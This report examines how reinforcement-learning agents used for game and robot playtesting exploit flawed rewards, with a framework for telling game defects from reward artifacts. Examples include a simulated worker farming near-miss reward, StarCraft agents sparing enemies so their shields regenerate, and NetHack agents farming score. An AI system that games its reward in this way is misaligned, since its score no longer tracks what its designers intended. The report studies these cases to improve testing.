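The clearest documented case of a tester's reward interfering with a test comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) examined the software that is supposed to keep a mobile factory robot from running into people. The learning agent was a simulated worker who chose a walking speed and direction to cause a collision. The robot's controller predicted the worker's movements and steered accordingly. In some configurations, laser scanners also triggered an emergency stop when someone came too close to the robot.

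This set-up is close to playtesting, because the researchers wanted the agent to succeed by exploiting a fault, and it sometimes did. In one collision, the worker exploited a gap between the areas the scanners covered, which is a real safety flaw.

Huck and colleagues gave every moment of the simulation a risk score. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on how fast the worker and the robot were moving. If the two weren't touching but the robot was in motion, the score was e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between them, so it approached 1 at very close range and faded quickly farther away. In every other case it was 0. They then tried two rewards based on this score:

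- The accumulated reward paid the current risk score at every time step, so the agent's return grew throughout the run.
- The maximum reward paid nothing until the last step, and then paid the single highest risk score of the run.

With the accumulated reward, the agent frequently learned to avoid the collision it was supposed to cause. The worker walked in front of the robot and received more reward as the distance shrank, until the scanner triggered an emergency stop. There was no reward while the robot was stationary, so the worker stepped out of the scanner's range, waited for the robot to start again, and walked back in front of it. The agent repeated this until the 30-second limit. A collision would have given far more reward in a single step, but it would also have ended the run.

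The researchers first tried to forbid the behaviour by adding a rule that ended a run if the worker stayed in the scanner's range for a long time without a collision. That reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The agent was still earning reward for near misses. Changing to the maximum reward removed that incentive, and the researchers found no further cases. It also cut average runtimes by 19% to 61%, depending on the configuration, because the agent dragged out fewer runs to the limit.

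The experiment combined three starting positions, three scanner settings and three methods (the two rewards and a random baseline), for 27 configurations. Huck and colleagues ran each configuration three times, for 81 runs of up to 20,000 attempts each. They report that the agent with the maximum reward found more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 configurations, and the agent with the accumulated reward did so in 19. The total of 27 is a little puzzling here, because nine of the 27 configurations are random sampling itself. Presumably they compared the methods run by run, since nine combinations of start and scanner with three runs each also make 27.

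The score of 19 means that learning beat random sampling more often than not, even with a reward that the agent could farm, so a flawed reward doesn't make all of a test's findings worthless. The variety of the findings hardly depended on the method. The researchers sorted collisions into nine types, or eight where there was no scanner. Across all nine combinations, the types found add up to 62 for the maximum reward, 61 for the accumulated reward and 59 for random sampling, out of a possible 78.

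Huck and colleagues name two possible causes of reward hacking in simulation-based testing. The simulator may contain simplifications or bugs, or the reward as written may differ from what the tester wanted. The stop-and-restart trick belongs to the second, since the scanner and the robot both behaved as designed. The first cause is only a nuisance to them, because they were testing the robot's controller and would learn nothing about it from a fault in the simulator. In a game test the simulator is the game, so a bug there may be what the tester is looking for.

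The maximum reward suits a tester who is looking for one severe event, but it doesn't fix every reward problem. In the example level, the agent would score 5 for collecting any number of coins and 10 for reaching the goal, so it would stop farming coins. But both routes to the goal would also score 10, so without discounting the agent would again have no reason to go through the wall. The study covers a single robot controller, and its researchers don't claim that the results hold in general.

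### Three cases from games

The cases that Dharna and colleagues collected come from people who wanted skilled players, not from playtesters. They are also anecdotes, so they show what can happen but not how often. But in each case the game appears to have worked as designed, which makes them useful for seeing what behavior a reward can produce without a bug.

The first example comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II* in which a separate agent controls each soldier. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan et al., 2019) gives the aim as winning as many battles as possible, but the default reward also gives agents points for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for victory. Some enemies belong to a race called the Protoss, whose shields slowly recover after an attack. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that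 the agents learned to spare these enemies, wait for their shields to regenerate and then shoot the shields down again, because each round of damage earned more reward.

Another team probably ran into shield farming too. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a battle in which the agents control three ranged units, called Stalkers, against five Protoss fighters that can attack only at close range. After a little training, the agents won almost every time. Later the average return rose quickly while the share of battles won fell and became unstable. The researchers attribute this to shield farming, though they say only that it "apparently" happened. Even if the cause was something else, the rising return and falling win rate are good evidence that the reward no longer matched the aim of winning.

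This reward had the same flaw as the circling bicycle's. The agents earned reward when a shield went down and lost nothing when it came back up. If the reward had been potential-based, with a potential that rose as the enemy's remaining health and shields fell, the agents would have lost about as much when the shields recovered as they gained from the next attack. Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, which agents can't farm but which gives them much less to learn from early in training.

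In the second case, the reward was for novelty. Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game in which thousands of actions can pass before anything important happens. To encourage exploration, he stored reduced copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave it a reward whenever the current screen was different enough from all of them. The agent soon found its way out of the first room, but then stayed in one part of the starting town that had animated flowers, moving water and people walking about. These kept combining into screens that counted as new, so the agent got more reward by staying there than by travelling to the next town.

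Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random static. Every frame is new, so an agent rewarded for novelty can keep earning reward by watching it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the flower watching required a reward for new screens, random animation in the game, and an agent that saw individual pixels. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen, after which the agent explored the rest of the map.

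Playtesters who reward exploration face the same risk, depending on what they count. Gordillo and colleagues counted the character's positions on the map, which waving grass does not change. Rewards based on images are more vulnerable. Raising the threshold for treating a screen as new may also cause testers to miss bugs, because a missing texture may change the screen less than a field of moving flowers does.

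*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method for converting novelty rewards into potential-based form, which makes them safe in the theorem's sense because they then guide an agent without changing which policies are optimal. This would suit Whidden, who wanted the agent to make progress in the game. It makes less sense for an agent whose only job is to cover the map, because novelty is then the whole objective, and a conversion that cancels it out over the episode leaves nothing to optimise.

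In the third case, the reward came from the game itself. *NetHack* is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface, a feat called Ascension. Agents manage this so rarely that a reward for it alone would teach them nothing. Researchers therefore commonly use the game's score as the reward, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending to lower levels. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed one monster after another. This raised their score reliably, so they had little reason to risk going deeper.

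This isn't strictly a reward artifact, because a human player would have received the same points for the same actions. It resembles the version of the coin that belongs to the game, as does the boat in *CoastRunners*, which circled for points instead of finishing its race. But it would be odd to file a bug report about *NetHack*'s scoring on this evidence, since the recognised goal is to get the amulet out, and a high score is no substitute for that. The mistake was using the score to measure progress towards Ascension. A studio that planned to rank players or award prizes by such a score would have good reason to treat the same behaviour as a defect and change the scoring before release.

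## How can a tester tell a game defect from a reward artifact?

When a trained agent does something strange, the tester has to decide who should deal with it. A hole in a wall is a job for the level designer, while a badly chosen reward is a job for the testers themselves. Two questions sort most cases:

- Does the behaviour pay under the game's own score or win condition?
- Does it use an event that the designers did not intend, such as a character passing through a wall?

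| | Uses an unintended event | Uses only intended events |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in the game | A defect that helps the player | A legitimate strategy |
| Doesn't pay in the game | An artifact that exposes a real defect | A pure reward artifact |

This grid is original to this report and is not an established industry scheme. It is closest to Huck and colleagues' distinction between simulator bugs and reward mistakes as causes of reward hacking. It has separate questions for the event and the payoff because one behaviour can involve both causes.

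Three of the four answers have already come up. Walking through the wall in the example level gets a player to the goal sooner, so the missing collision mesh is a defect that helps the player. Crossing the footbridge is a legitimate strategy, and collecting coins that only the tester rewards is a pure reward artifact.

A reward artifact can expose a real defect. Suppose a tester gives an agent a reward of 0.1 for every metre its character moves, to keep it from standing idle, and 10 for reaching a goal 20 metres away, which ends the episode. One wall is badly configured, so the character can repeatedly push a few centimetres into it and be pushed back out by the physics engine. If this moves the character 5 centimetres per frame at 60 frames per second, it covers 3 metres per second, compared with 2 when walking. Shaking in the wall for a 120-second episode earns 36, while walking to the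 goal earns 12. The agent can't see the clock, so it can't time a late dash for the goal, and it shakes until the episode ends. The shaking is a reward artifact because a player would gain nothing from it, but the wall is still defective because characters shouldn't be able to enter it.

The tester should answer the question about payoff separately for the game's score and its win condition, because an exploit can help with one and not the other. The *NetHack* agents that killed monsters on the early levels raised their score without getting any closer to the amulet. If the coins in the example level are part of the game, a player who goes straight through the wall wins early but has no coins. A tester who checked only the score would conclude that the shortcut doesn't help, and one who checked only the win condition would overlook the coin farming. When the two results differ, the tester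 should report both, since the studio may use the score for a leaderboard or barely use it.

To benefit a player, an exploit also has to bring a better result than playing as intended. A player who walks round the wall instead of going through the hole still wins, but 6 seconds later. Those 6 seconds matter if the game keeps time or an opponent is racing for the same goal. Otherwise, the hole is still a defect, but it may not help anyone.

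When testers ask whether something was intended, they should ask about a specific event. If they asked about the whole plan, every clever tactic would count as a defect. A level designer can easily say whether a character should be able to pass through a particular wall. A weakness in the *NHL 26* goalkeeper is harder to judge, because it may not involve any single event that is clearly wrong.

Neither question helps if the behaviour can't happen in the game players will get. So the tester also has to rule out a harness artifact, which exists only because of the harness or the modified test build.

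### Motive and opportunity

An exploit usually needs a reward that favors it and a game that allows it, and the agent also has to come across it during training. If the tester changes the reward so that it no longer favors the exploit, or the game so that it no longer allows it, the exploit will usually disappear. Its disappearance therefore doesn't show that the other one was free of faults.

With the shaking agent, the tester could remove the movement bonus, repair the wall, or do both. Without discounting, the best behaviour in each case would be:

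| Change | Best behaviour | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shakes in the wall until time runs out | 36 |
| Remove the movement bonus | Walks to the goal | 10 |
| Repair the wall | Wanders about until time runs out | 24 |
| Do both | Walks to the goal | 10 |

Either removing the bonus or repairing the wall stops the shaking. A tester who only removes the bonus leaves a faulty wall in the game, and one who only repairs the wall leaves a reward that is still higher for wandering than for finishing. The tester needs to make each change separately to see that there are two problems.

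The rule has exceptions. An agent exploring at random may pass through a hole without any incentive to. The opportunity an agent exploits also may not be a fault. Coin farming, for example, requires only that coins reappear, which the designers may have planned.

In one racing game, changing the reward was enough to change the agents' behaviour. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for progress along the centre line of the track. The agents ground along the walls instead of braking for sharp curves. The researchers attributed this to the discounting of later rewards, which reduces the incentive to brake now in order to go faster later. They added a penalty for touching a wall, proportional to the square of the car's speed, and the resulting agents beat the fastest recorded human laps.

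The walls behaved as before, because the researchers wanted a fast driver and had no reason to change them. A later project, *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), also penalised wall contact to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly. A playtester would still have to ask whether a car should be able to use walls this way, because human players can drive into them too, and the training penalty doesn't affect their lap times.

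### Replaying the inputs

The easiest tests start from a run the tester has already recorded. The tester turns learning off, restores the starting state and replays the same inputs. If the character went through a wall in the original run and does so again, those inputs are enough to cause the event in that build. The tester can then give a programmer a short recording that reproduces the event without the neural network.

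A successful replay doesn't explain why the agent chose those inputs. It also doesn't rule out a harness artifact, because a replay in the same harness can reproduce the harness's faults.

Developers were using replay to find bugs well before they had learning agents to test with. *A Survey of Video Game Testing* (2021) describes how the developer of an independent game, *Retro City Rampage*, logged his inputs, had the engine play them back and compared the output files. This works only if the game is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. The developer recommended initialising every variable and writing a random number generator that the tester can control.

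Hernández Bécares, Costero Valero and Gómez Martín (2016), in *An approach to automated videogame beta testing*, recorded the game's internal messages as well as the player's inputs. If a bullet hitting an enemy appears in the original log but not in the replay's log, the tester knows to look at the physics. Comparing the logs could also show exactly when a wall failed to register a collision. But even a slight change to the map made the recorded inputs useless, because the character would walk to where things used to be.

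A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that the game is sound. Sony's testers had to work around this problem in *Astro's Playroom*, a PlayStation 5 platform game. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Sony developers share how machine learning can improve QA*, the testers replayed exact button presses only in menus and in sections where nothing could affect the character's movement. Where players controlled the camera or enemies reacted to them, the testers instead used a model trained on about 10 to 20 human plays of each section.

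Riot Games ran into the same difficulty with an agent driven by a language model. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) converted the agent's successful runs through a role-playing game into scripts that could test later builds cheaply. Some scripts failed because they relied on the recorded coordinates of characters who move around, or on an item being in a particular inventory slot. Maniar and Banatt therefore had the scripts read the game state after each action and choose the next step based on it.

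Scripts like these are good for checking that a quest still works. They're less suitable for preserving an exploit, because the conversion removes exploration and steps that can't be repeated, and a model then revises the script until it completes the quest. These changes could remove the odd movement that triggered a fault. A tester investigating an exploit should keep the original recording.

### Scoring the run by the game's own rules

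The tester can also ignore the agent's reward and work out what the recorded run was worth in the game by checking whether the player won, how long it took, and what the final score was. This answers the grid's question about payoff without another run.

The robot tests by Huck and colleagues show why the separate score is useful. Alongside the reward, they wrote a yes-or-no rule that counted any collision between the worker and the robot as unsafe, unless the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, because neither would reveal a flaw in the robot. They compared methods by the number of collisions found, so an agent got no credit for farming reward from near misses. In the *StarCraft II* battles, the falling win rate was a similar sign of trouble while the return was rising.

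In Maniar and Banatt's bug-finding trials, the agent reports its own progress, but a quest counts as complete only when the game engine records it as complete.

The result is only as reliable as the records, though. In the hockey study by Fuchs and colleagues, the software recorded a scoring strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so when agents found ways to score without shooting, it did not add these to its list of known strategies. This was a bug in the testers' own set-up, since the goals were real. A recording can also end before a slow strategy succeeds.

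A tester can't tell from the score whether the agent used a bug. A skilled legitimate run and a run through a missing wall may both appear as fast wins, so the tester still has to look at what happened during the run.

### Removing a reward term

To check whether the reward caused the behaviour, the tester removes one suspicious term from it and trains a new agent. If the behaviour doesn't return, that term probably helped to cause it. This test has the best published support of the six. When Huck and colleagues stopped rewarding accumulated risk, their agents stopped farming near misses. The *Gran Turismo* researchers made the comparison by adding a penalty instead.

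The *Gran Turismo* work also shows how a change to the reward can replace one artifact with another. Before settling on a speed-dependent penalty, Fuchs, Song and colleagues tried fixed penalties for touching a wall. Depending on the size of the penalty, the agents either didn't react or braked fully and stood still. A tester who saw the agents standing still could say that the wall-grinding had stopped, but would have learned nothing new about the walls.

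The test can also miss a cause when two terms reward the same behaviour. If the example level rewarded both coins and fidgeting, the agent might stay at the starting point even after the coins were removed. Each attempt also takes time. The *Gran Turismo* agents needed 56 to 73 hours of training to beat the best human lap, while the hockey agents took between 16 minutes and about two and a half hours when trained one at a time.

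MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, provide a cheaper first check. Many agents learn an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return they will get after taking action a in state s. The researchers' agents learn a separate estimate for each reward term, and the total is the weighted sum

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + w_mQ_m(s, a).

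To measure how much a term influences a decision, the researchers take it out of the sum and see how far the preferred action moves:

influence of term i in state s = ‖ argmax_a Q(s, a) − argmax_a Q_{¬i}(s, a) ‖.

Here argmax_a is the action with the highest estimate, and Q_{¬i} is the sum without term i. In practice they approximate this with one small improvement step in each case.

A reward term can be large and still have little influence. In the example level, the distance reward has little influence because it's the same for both routes. The coins should have a strong influence at the starting point, because without them the agent has no reason to stay.

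The measure doesn't require retraining the agent, but it covers only one step of improvement, so it can't show what a retrained agent would do. A reward term can also appear unimportant because a stronger one outweighs it, then dominate the agent's behavior once the tester removes the stronger one. The researchers demonstrated their tools on standard control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, and did not try to trace exploits in a game under development.

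### Repairing the suspected fault

A tester can also check whether a fault made an exploit possible by repairing the fault and retraining. The tester fills the hole in the wall, leaves the reward unchanged and trains a new agent. If the new agent takes the long way round, the hole probably made the shortcut possible. If it still collects coins for two minutes, the hole didn't cause the farming.

After a repair, a new agent may by chance fail to find an exploit that still exists. Fuchs and colleagues warn that the exploit's absence from a second run is not enough to show that the repair worked. The repair may also have unintended effects. For instance, a thicker wall might change what the agent's ray casts detect or block a route that was supposed to be open.

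The same logic applies in reverse to trials with planted bugs. Maniar and Banatt built 48 sets of quests, each with one clean version and one with a planted bug in the same scenario. If an agent reports a problem only in the version with the planted bug, that bug is the likely cause. The clean versions can also contain unplanted bugs, so a report from one isn't necessarily a false alarm. But they used these pairs to measure how many bugs language models could find, and did no retraining. The case for using a repair to tell a game defect from a reward artifact still rests mostly on reasoning.

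### Having a person reproduce it

If a person can repeat the exploit with a controller, players can probably do it too. Some researchers therefore limit their agents to roughly what a person could do. In the hockey study, Fuchs and colleagues gave the agents an ordinary controller's sticks and some of its buttons, let them act only once every five frames, and smoothed the stick movements. They still expect playtesters to copy a strategy by hand when checking whether a fix has worked.

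The *Gran Turismo* researchers estimated that a person could turn a steering wheel at most 0.03 radians in a single frame, and they held their agents to that limit during evaluation. They set similar limits on the throttle and brake. Lap times hardly changed, which is good evidence that the agents weren't winning through impossibly quick movements. The test doesn't show that a person could match their timing over a whole lap.

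A person's failure to reproduce an exploit is harder to interpret than a success. Suppose a tester has a one-in-ten chance of making a difficult jump on each attempt. The chance of failing 20 times in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%. After release, far more people will try the jump, and some will practise for weeks. The helicopters that Gillberg and colleagues worked on were hard to steer, so a person's failure to reproduce an exploit with them would have been very weak evidence about the exploit.

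The tester should reproduce the event that matters, which may be simpler than the agent's whole behaviour. Nobody can flick a stick back and forth 60 times a second, as the shaking agent does. But if holding the stick towards the wall gets part of the character inside it, the tester has confirmed the defect.

### Returning to the ordinary build

The remaining test is to repeat the behaviour in the ordinary build, at normal speed and without the harness. Gillberg and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of how much can change between a test set-up and a game in production. For *Battlefield 2042*, they worked through three environments:

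- The prototype, which they built in the Unity game engine, had the same controls as the final game, but the helicopter's thrust, torque and turning radius did not match exactly.
- The test range ran in the real game with the real helicopter. It was a flat level without textures or solid objects, so the team could run many more agents at once.
- The production environment was the full game.

They built a similar test range for *Dead Space*, with a larger zero-gravity area than the one in the full game.

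These simplifications make sense for teaching an agent to fly, but they complicate a search for defects. An agent in the test range could learn a path through a space that a building occupies in the full game. It also couldn't get caught on that building's balcony, because the test range doesn't include the building. The paper doesn't report either case, but a tester should check for both.

A video wouldn't show some differences between an agent's test conditions and a player's game. EA's AutoPlayers system often sends the game internal commands instead of button presses, which might allow an action that the normal controls would block. Testers can also make the system's bots invincible, so a bot might cross a fire that would kill a player. Gillberg and colleagues recommend starting from the most stable version of the game and accepting updates only once training works, so by the time an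 agent finds a fault, the developers may already have removed it from the current version.

Agents driven by language models can also have this problem. Maniar and Banatt gave theirs commands such as "talk to this character", which walk the player over and open the dialogue automatically, so a broken dialogue button might go unnoticed. In the main runs that measured whether the agent could finish the game, the player was also invincible and won every fight instantly, although a separate case study used normal combat. Sony's set-up for *Astro's Playroom* was much closer to ordinary play, because the testing software received the picture from a real console and sent back controller inputs.

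Running the game faster than normal can create a hole that doesn't exist at normal speed, as the parked helicopters that fell through the ground showed. This happens because a physics engine checks for collisions only at intervals. If the engine makes 50 checks per second of game time, a character walking at 2 metres per second moves 4 centimetres between checks. If the faster simulation leaves only 2 checks per second of game time, the character moves a metre between them and can pass through a thin wall without the engine detecting a collision.

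A Unity employee gave the same explanation in a 2020 forum thread, autoli's *Can the timescale be used for an training acceleration?*, warning that objects might tunnel through walls if the developer increased the speed too much. The current documentation for Unity's training software, *Package Limitations*, allows physics to run at up to 100 times normal speed but warns that some game code may fall out of sync with the agent's decisions, because the agent follows the physics clock while that code runs once per displayed frame. For example, a door that a programmer moves once per frame might close too late to stop an agent that has acted several times since the last frame.

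If the exploit disappears in the ordinary build, the tester knows that some difference from the training build mattered but not which one. Removing the differences one at a time can narrow it down, and game speed is an obvious place to start. It's better to test with the recorded inputs or a person than with the trained agent, which may fail simply because the full game gives it unfamiliar observations. This is part of the reason Luo and colleagues treat production use as a separate achievement from a high return in training.

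The harness can also expose a fault in the game itself. One of the agents at Riot got stuck between a cart and a large rock because the rock's collision shape conflicted with the navigation mesh. Human players steer by eye, but computer-controlled characters use the mesh and could get stuck in the same place. Maniar and Banatt therefore count broken navigation meshes as bugs that the developers should fix.

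Their account is also one of the most recent descriptions of how a studio sorts the results. They exclude failures that come only from the agent's tools. An automated judge then sorts the remaining reports into planted bugs, unintended bugs, false reports and inconclusive ones. It has no category for reward artifacts because the researchers didn't train the agent on a reward. For agents that learn from a reward, none of these published accounts describes applying all six tests to a single exploit, so it is not yet known how often the full set gives the right answer.

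### The tests on the example level

Suppose the tester's coins are still in the example level, the game ranks players by time, and the agent learns the strategy that earns the most reward. The video shows a character that collects coins for 116 seconds and then walks through a wall. By the game's rules, this is a terrible run because it finishes 110 seconds later than the intended route. A tester who considered only the finishing time would call the run a reward artifact and miss the hole in the wall.

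It helps to divide the recording where the behaviour changes. The first 116 seconds contain no unintended event and no progress towards the goal. The last 4 seconds contain a character going through a wall, and a player who did only that would beat one who took the intended route. Retraining with one change at a time separates the causes:

| | Wall as built | Wall repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Tester pays for coins | Collects coins, then goes through the wall (73) | Collects coins, then walks round (68) |
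| Tester doesn't pay for coins | Goes straight through the wall (16) | Walks round (13) |

The numbers in brackets are the returns of the best strategies without discounting. Unlike the shaking agent's behavior, this agent's behavior comes from two separate problems. The coin reward makes it wait, and the missing collision mesh gives it a shortcut. With the coins removed, the agent uses the hole immediately, which makes the hole easier to see. Removing the time penalty as well could hide the hole again.

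If the agent never leaves the coins, the tester would never see the character go through the wall, however often they replayed the run. They would have to remove the coins and retrain the agent to discover that the wall was faulty.

A person can settle most of what remains in a few minutes by opening the ordinary build and walking into the wall. If the character comes out on the other side, the level designer has a bug to fix, whatever the agent's reward was. If the wall is solid, the tester should rerun the test build at normal speed, in case the hole was there only because the physics engine was missing collisions. The person can also stand at the starting point for a while and watch the score. If it doesn't change, the coins exist only in the tester's reward. If it rises, the coins are part of the game, and the tester should ask the designers whether they meant players to earn points that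 way.

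## Who decides whether a winning strategy is a defect?

The goalie in *NHL 26* is a harder case than a hole in a wall. A strategy that scores repeatedly succeeds under the game's own rules, and the puck should sometimes get past the goalie. Neither the reward nor a recording can show whether the designers meant that shot to work so often.

The method Fuchs and colleagues used in their hockey tests collects strategies that beat the goalie, and people then have to decide which are exploits.

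### One attacker against the goalie

The test reduces hockey to one attacker, controlled by the agent, and one goalie, controlled by the game. The attacker starts near the centre line, at a slightly different spot each time. The agent observes the position, velocity and orientation of the puck, the net and the goalie relative to the attacker, and its own last eight actions.

The agent uses one control stick to skate, another to move the hockey stick, and five buttons for dekes, feints that draw the goalie out of position. To limit its play to what a human could do, its stick movements are smoothed and it acts only once every five frames, which is 12 times per second if the game runs at 60 frames per second.

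The agent is rewarded for goals and also gets shaping rewards for puck progress and shot quality, which the game calculates internally. Training stops when the agent reaches a 90% scoring rate or goes 50,000 steps without improving. Because the researchers track the scoring rate separately, they could easily spot an agent that only collected the shaping rewards.

A designer also has to consider that the test has no defenders, so a shot that nearly always goes in there may be hard to set up in a full match.

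### Paying only for new shots

In the 20 ordinary training runs, nine agents settled on a snapshot (a quick shot with little wind-up) from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven settled on a backhand from the right.

If a tester thinks both shots are exploits, someone has to improve the goalie before further training is likely to reveal anything else. If the tester thinks both are acceptable, there is nothing to fix, and the agents will go on finding the same two shots. Fuchs and colleagues' solution is Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), which stops paying for strategies it has already found:

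1. Train an agent until it meets one of the stopping rules.
2. Let the best version of that agent play until it has scored 100 goals. Record its most common shot type and the average position of the puck when it shot.
3. Add this strategy to a list, provided that the agent scores at least 10% of the time.
4. Train a new agent from scratch, with no reward for strategies similar to any on the list.
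5. Repeat.

A strategy z consists of a shot type and a shot position. It counts as new if, for every strategy z′ already on the list,

type(z) ≠ type(z′) or distance(z, z′) > 2 m.

The next agent receives the ordinary reward if z is new and 0 if it isn't. The 2-metre limit came from the *NHL* development team's feedback. Earlier methods for finding varied strategies often have settings that only a specialist can interpret, such as a fraction of the highest achievable reward, but a playtester can look at a circle on the ice and decide whether it should be larger.

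The researchers ran RAID twice on a single PC. Ten rounds took 14 hours and 30 rounds took 48 hours. In each run, the first ten agents found the two shots from ordinary training and eight more. In the longer run, 11 of the 30 agents failed to reach the 10% scoring rate, and only 3 of the last 11 succeeded, so the researchers stopped.

RAID does not add failed shots to the list, so a later agent can try them again. When an agent scores less than 10% of the time, the goalie may defend well against that shot, or the agent may have learned badly.

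### What a later find means

The tenth strategy on the list is a different kind of evidence from the first, because RAID stops rewarding each strategy it finds before looking for the next. Suppose shot A goes in 80% of the time, shot B 60% and shot C 15%. Ordinary training would tend to find A, while RAID finds A, then B, then C. Shot C passes the 10% threshold, but a player who knows about A has no reason to use it, and a goalie who stops it 85% of the time may be doing what the designers want.

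Shot C is still worth knowing about, because it could become the best shot left if the developers fix A and B, and the tester has already seen it. This prediction is uncertain, because a goalie who moves differently to stop A may become better or worse at stopping C.

The mask also makes the tester's reward differ from the game's score, since only the first agent is rewarded for every goal. An agent in a later round might skate past an easy chance at A's position because a goal from there is not rewarded. A player in the same position would shoot, so on video this could look like a fault in the agent or a strangely elaborate plan.

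Masking can also hide exploits. In the longer run, agents 12 and 13 shot from almost the same place but skated there from opposite sides, one taking a backhand and the other a snapshot. RAID kept both because the shot types differed. If both had ended in a backhand, the second agent would have received no reward for its strategy, even though it might have beaten the goalie for a different reason.

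RAID can also start with a list testers have written of known exploits still waiting for a fix or strategies the designers want to keep, so that it doesn't rediscover them. But putting a legitimate backhand on the list removes the reward for every backhand within 2 metres, including any that works only because of a mistake in the goalie's behaviour.

In other cases the mask covers too little. The eighth agent in the shorter run shot from two different places, depending on where it started. RAID recorded their average position, and about a third of the shots fell outside the 2-metre circle around it. If two thirds of an agent's shots come from one spot and one third from another 4 metres away, the average lies about 1.3 metres from the first and 2.7 metres from the second, so the circle misses the second. If the shots were split evenly between two spots 5 metres apart, the circle would miss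 both. A later agent can then earn reward for the same shots, and the tester may count one weakness twice. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters before recording them.

The researchers' software at first failed to record goals scored without a shot, so the mask did not cover them and later agents could still earn reward for scoring them. RAID now uses the puck's last position before the goal for these goals. The bug came from an assumption about how people score, although the search was meant to find ways of scoring that nobody had thought of.

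### What the six matches show

The best evidence that RAID finds real exploits is still that six finds from its first run matched ones human testers had made earlier. The development team had judged the testers' six finds before the agents started. Fuchs and colleagues don't reveal which six they were, because players could use the information to exploit the game. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking how close the matches were.

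The six matches also can't be turned into a success rate, because the researchers do not report how many strategies they showed the team in that first run, how many of the others the team considered acceptable, or how many known exploits the agents missed. Six matches out of seven strategies would mean something different from six out of 30. The study shows that RAID can produce a useful list for experts to review, but not how much time they would waste reviewing it.

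### Checking whether a fix worked

After the developers change the goalie, running RAID again can't confirm that an exploit is gone. RAID's two runs found many of the same strategies, but in a different order, and each found some that the other missed. Suppose a run has a 70% chance of finding a particular exploit that still works. One run would then have a 30% chance of missing it. The chance that three independent runs would all miss it is about 3%, but they would take 42 hours if each takes 14.

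The old agent isn't a reliable check either. It has adapted so closely to the old goalie that a slight change can make it fail, even when a person could still score with the same idea. Fuchs and colleagues therefore leave this check to playtesters, who copy the strategy by hand.

An older EA project offers a partial alternative. Southey, Xiao and colleagues (2005), in *Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis by Machine Learning*, tested the football game *FIFA 99* by sampling situations instead of training an agent to play. One of their scenarios also had a single shooter and a goalkeeper. Six coordinates described each trial, two each for the shooter, the goalkeeper and the target of the kick. Their software ran random trials, learned simple rules about where shots went in, then ran more trials near the edges of those rules to make them more accurate.

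They suggested keeping a fixed set of trials and rerunning it as the game changed. For a goalkeeper, this would show whether the same shots still went in, without needing a new agent to rediscover them. The method works best when a few numbers describe the whole attack. A deke that responds to the goalie's movements is harder to reduce to a fixed trial.

### Where designers draw the line

Southey and colleagues looked for "sweet spots", where a player could score repeatedly with unreasonable ease, and left the designer to decide whether the results were acceptable. In one scenario, a player taking a corner kick could aim at a large area around one goalpost and have a better than 40% chance of scoring if a single teammate touched the ball. When the researchers watched the simulations, they saw a nearby defender run away from the ball. Few designers would want that behavior, which made the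 decision easier. The researchers also ignored very small sweet spots, since a person couldn't hit them reliably.

A goalie's behaviour often contains no obvious mistake, so designers have to compare the results with the game they want. EA's *NHL 26 Gameplay Deep Dive*, which explains the game's changes to players, contains several judgements of this kind. In earlier games, according to EA, a quick move from forehand to backhand or a pass across the front of the goal could beat the goalie "too easily". Both are ordinary hockey plays. EA kept them and changed how goalies anticipate shots and close gaps, so its complaint was about how often the plays worked.

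EA gave different reasons for other changes. In *NHL 25*, players could hold down a control that kept them facing the puck while skating up the ice, with little disadvantage. This was becoming the dominant way to carry the puck, so EA penalized repeated use to keep play varied. Players were also skating straight at an opponent and spinning 180 degrees at the last moment to deliver a hip check at full strength. EA said hip checks were not meant to work this way, and weakened them after a sharp turn to fit its idea of how hockey should look.

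A shot's type and position aren't enough to identify an exploit. EA gave its virtual Leon Draisaitl a tendency to shoot from sharp angles near the goal line because the real player often does. The December update described in EA's *NHL 26* (2025) later improved goalies' reactions to these shots. The designers wanted players to attempt them and goalies to handle them better. A tester who reports such a shot should include its scoring rate and how much effort it takes, since the designers may object only to those.

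None of these announcements connects a change to the agents' findings, so they show how EA explains its decisions but not what RAID contributed to them.

### Techniques that designers kept

Designers sometimes keep a technique they did not plan. The fighting game *Street Fighter II* (1991) became famous for letting players interrupt an ordinary attack with a special move, a technique known as cancelling. *Street Fighter II designer opens up about the cancelling 'bug'* (Rose, 2013) quotes the game's lead designer, Akira Nishitani, on its origin. The team had made the timing of special moves more forgiving, and then discovered that players could perform one straight after landing an ordinary hit. They found this interesting and kept it. Nishitani said he "wouldn't call it a bug" because the team made that choice during development.

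A playtesting agent's report of cancelling as unintended behaviour would have been correct before the team discussed it, but after the team's decision the same report would have described a feature.

The disagreement over the shooter *Quake III Arena* (1999) was within its studio, id Software, as well as between the studio and its players. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin's *What is Strafe Jumping?* traces a technique that lets players reach up to twice the normal running speed by combining jumps with carefully angled movement.

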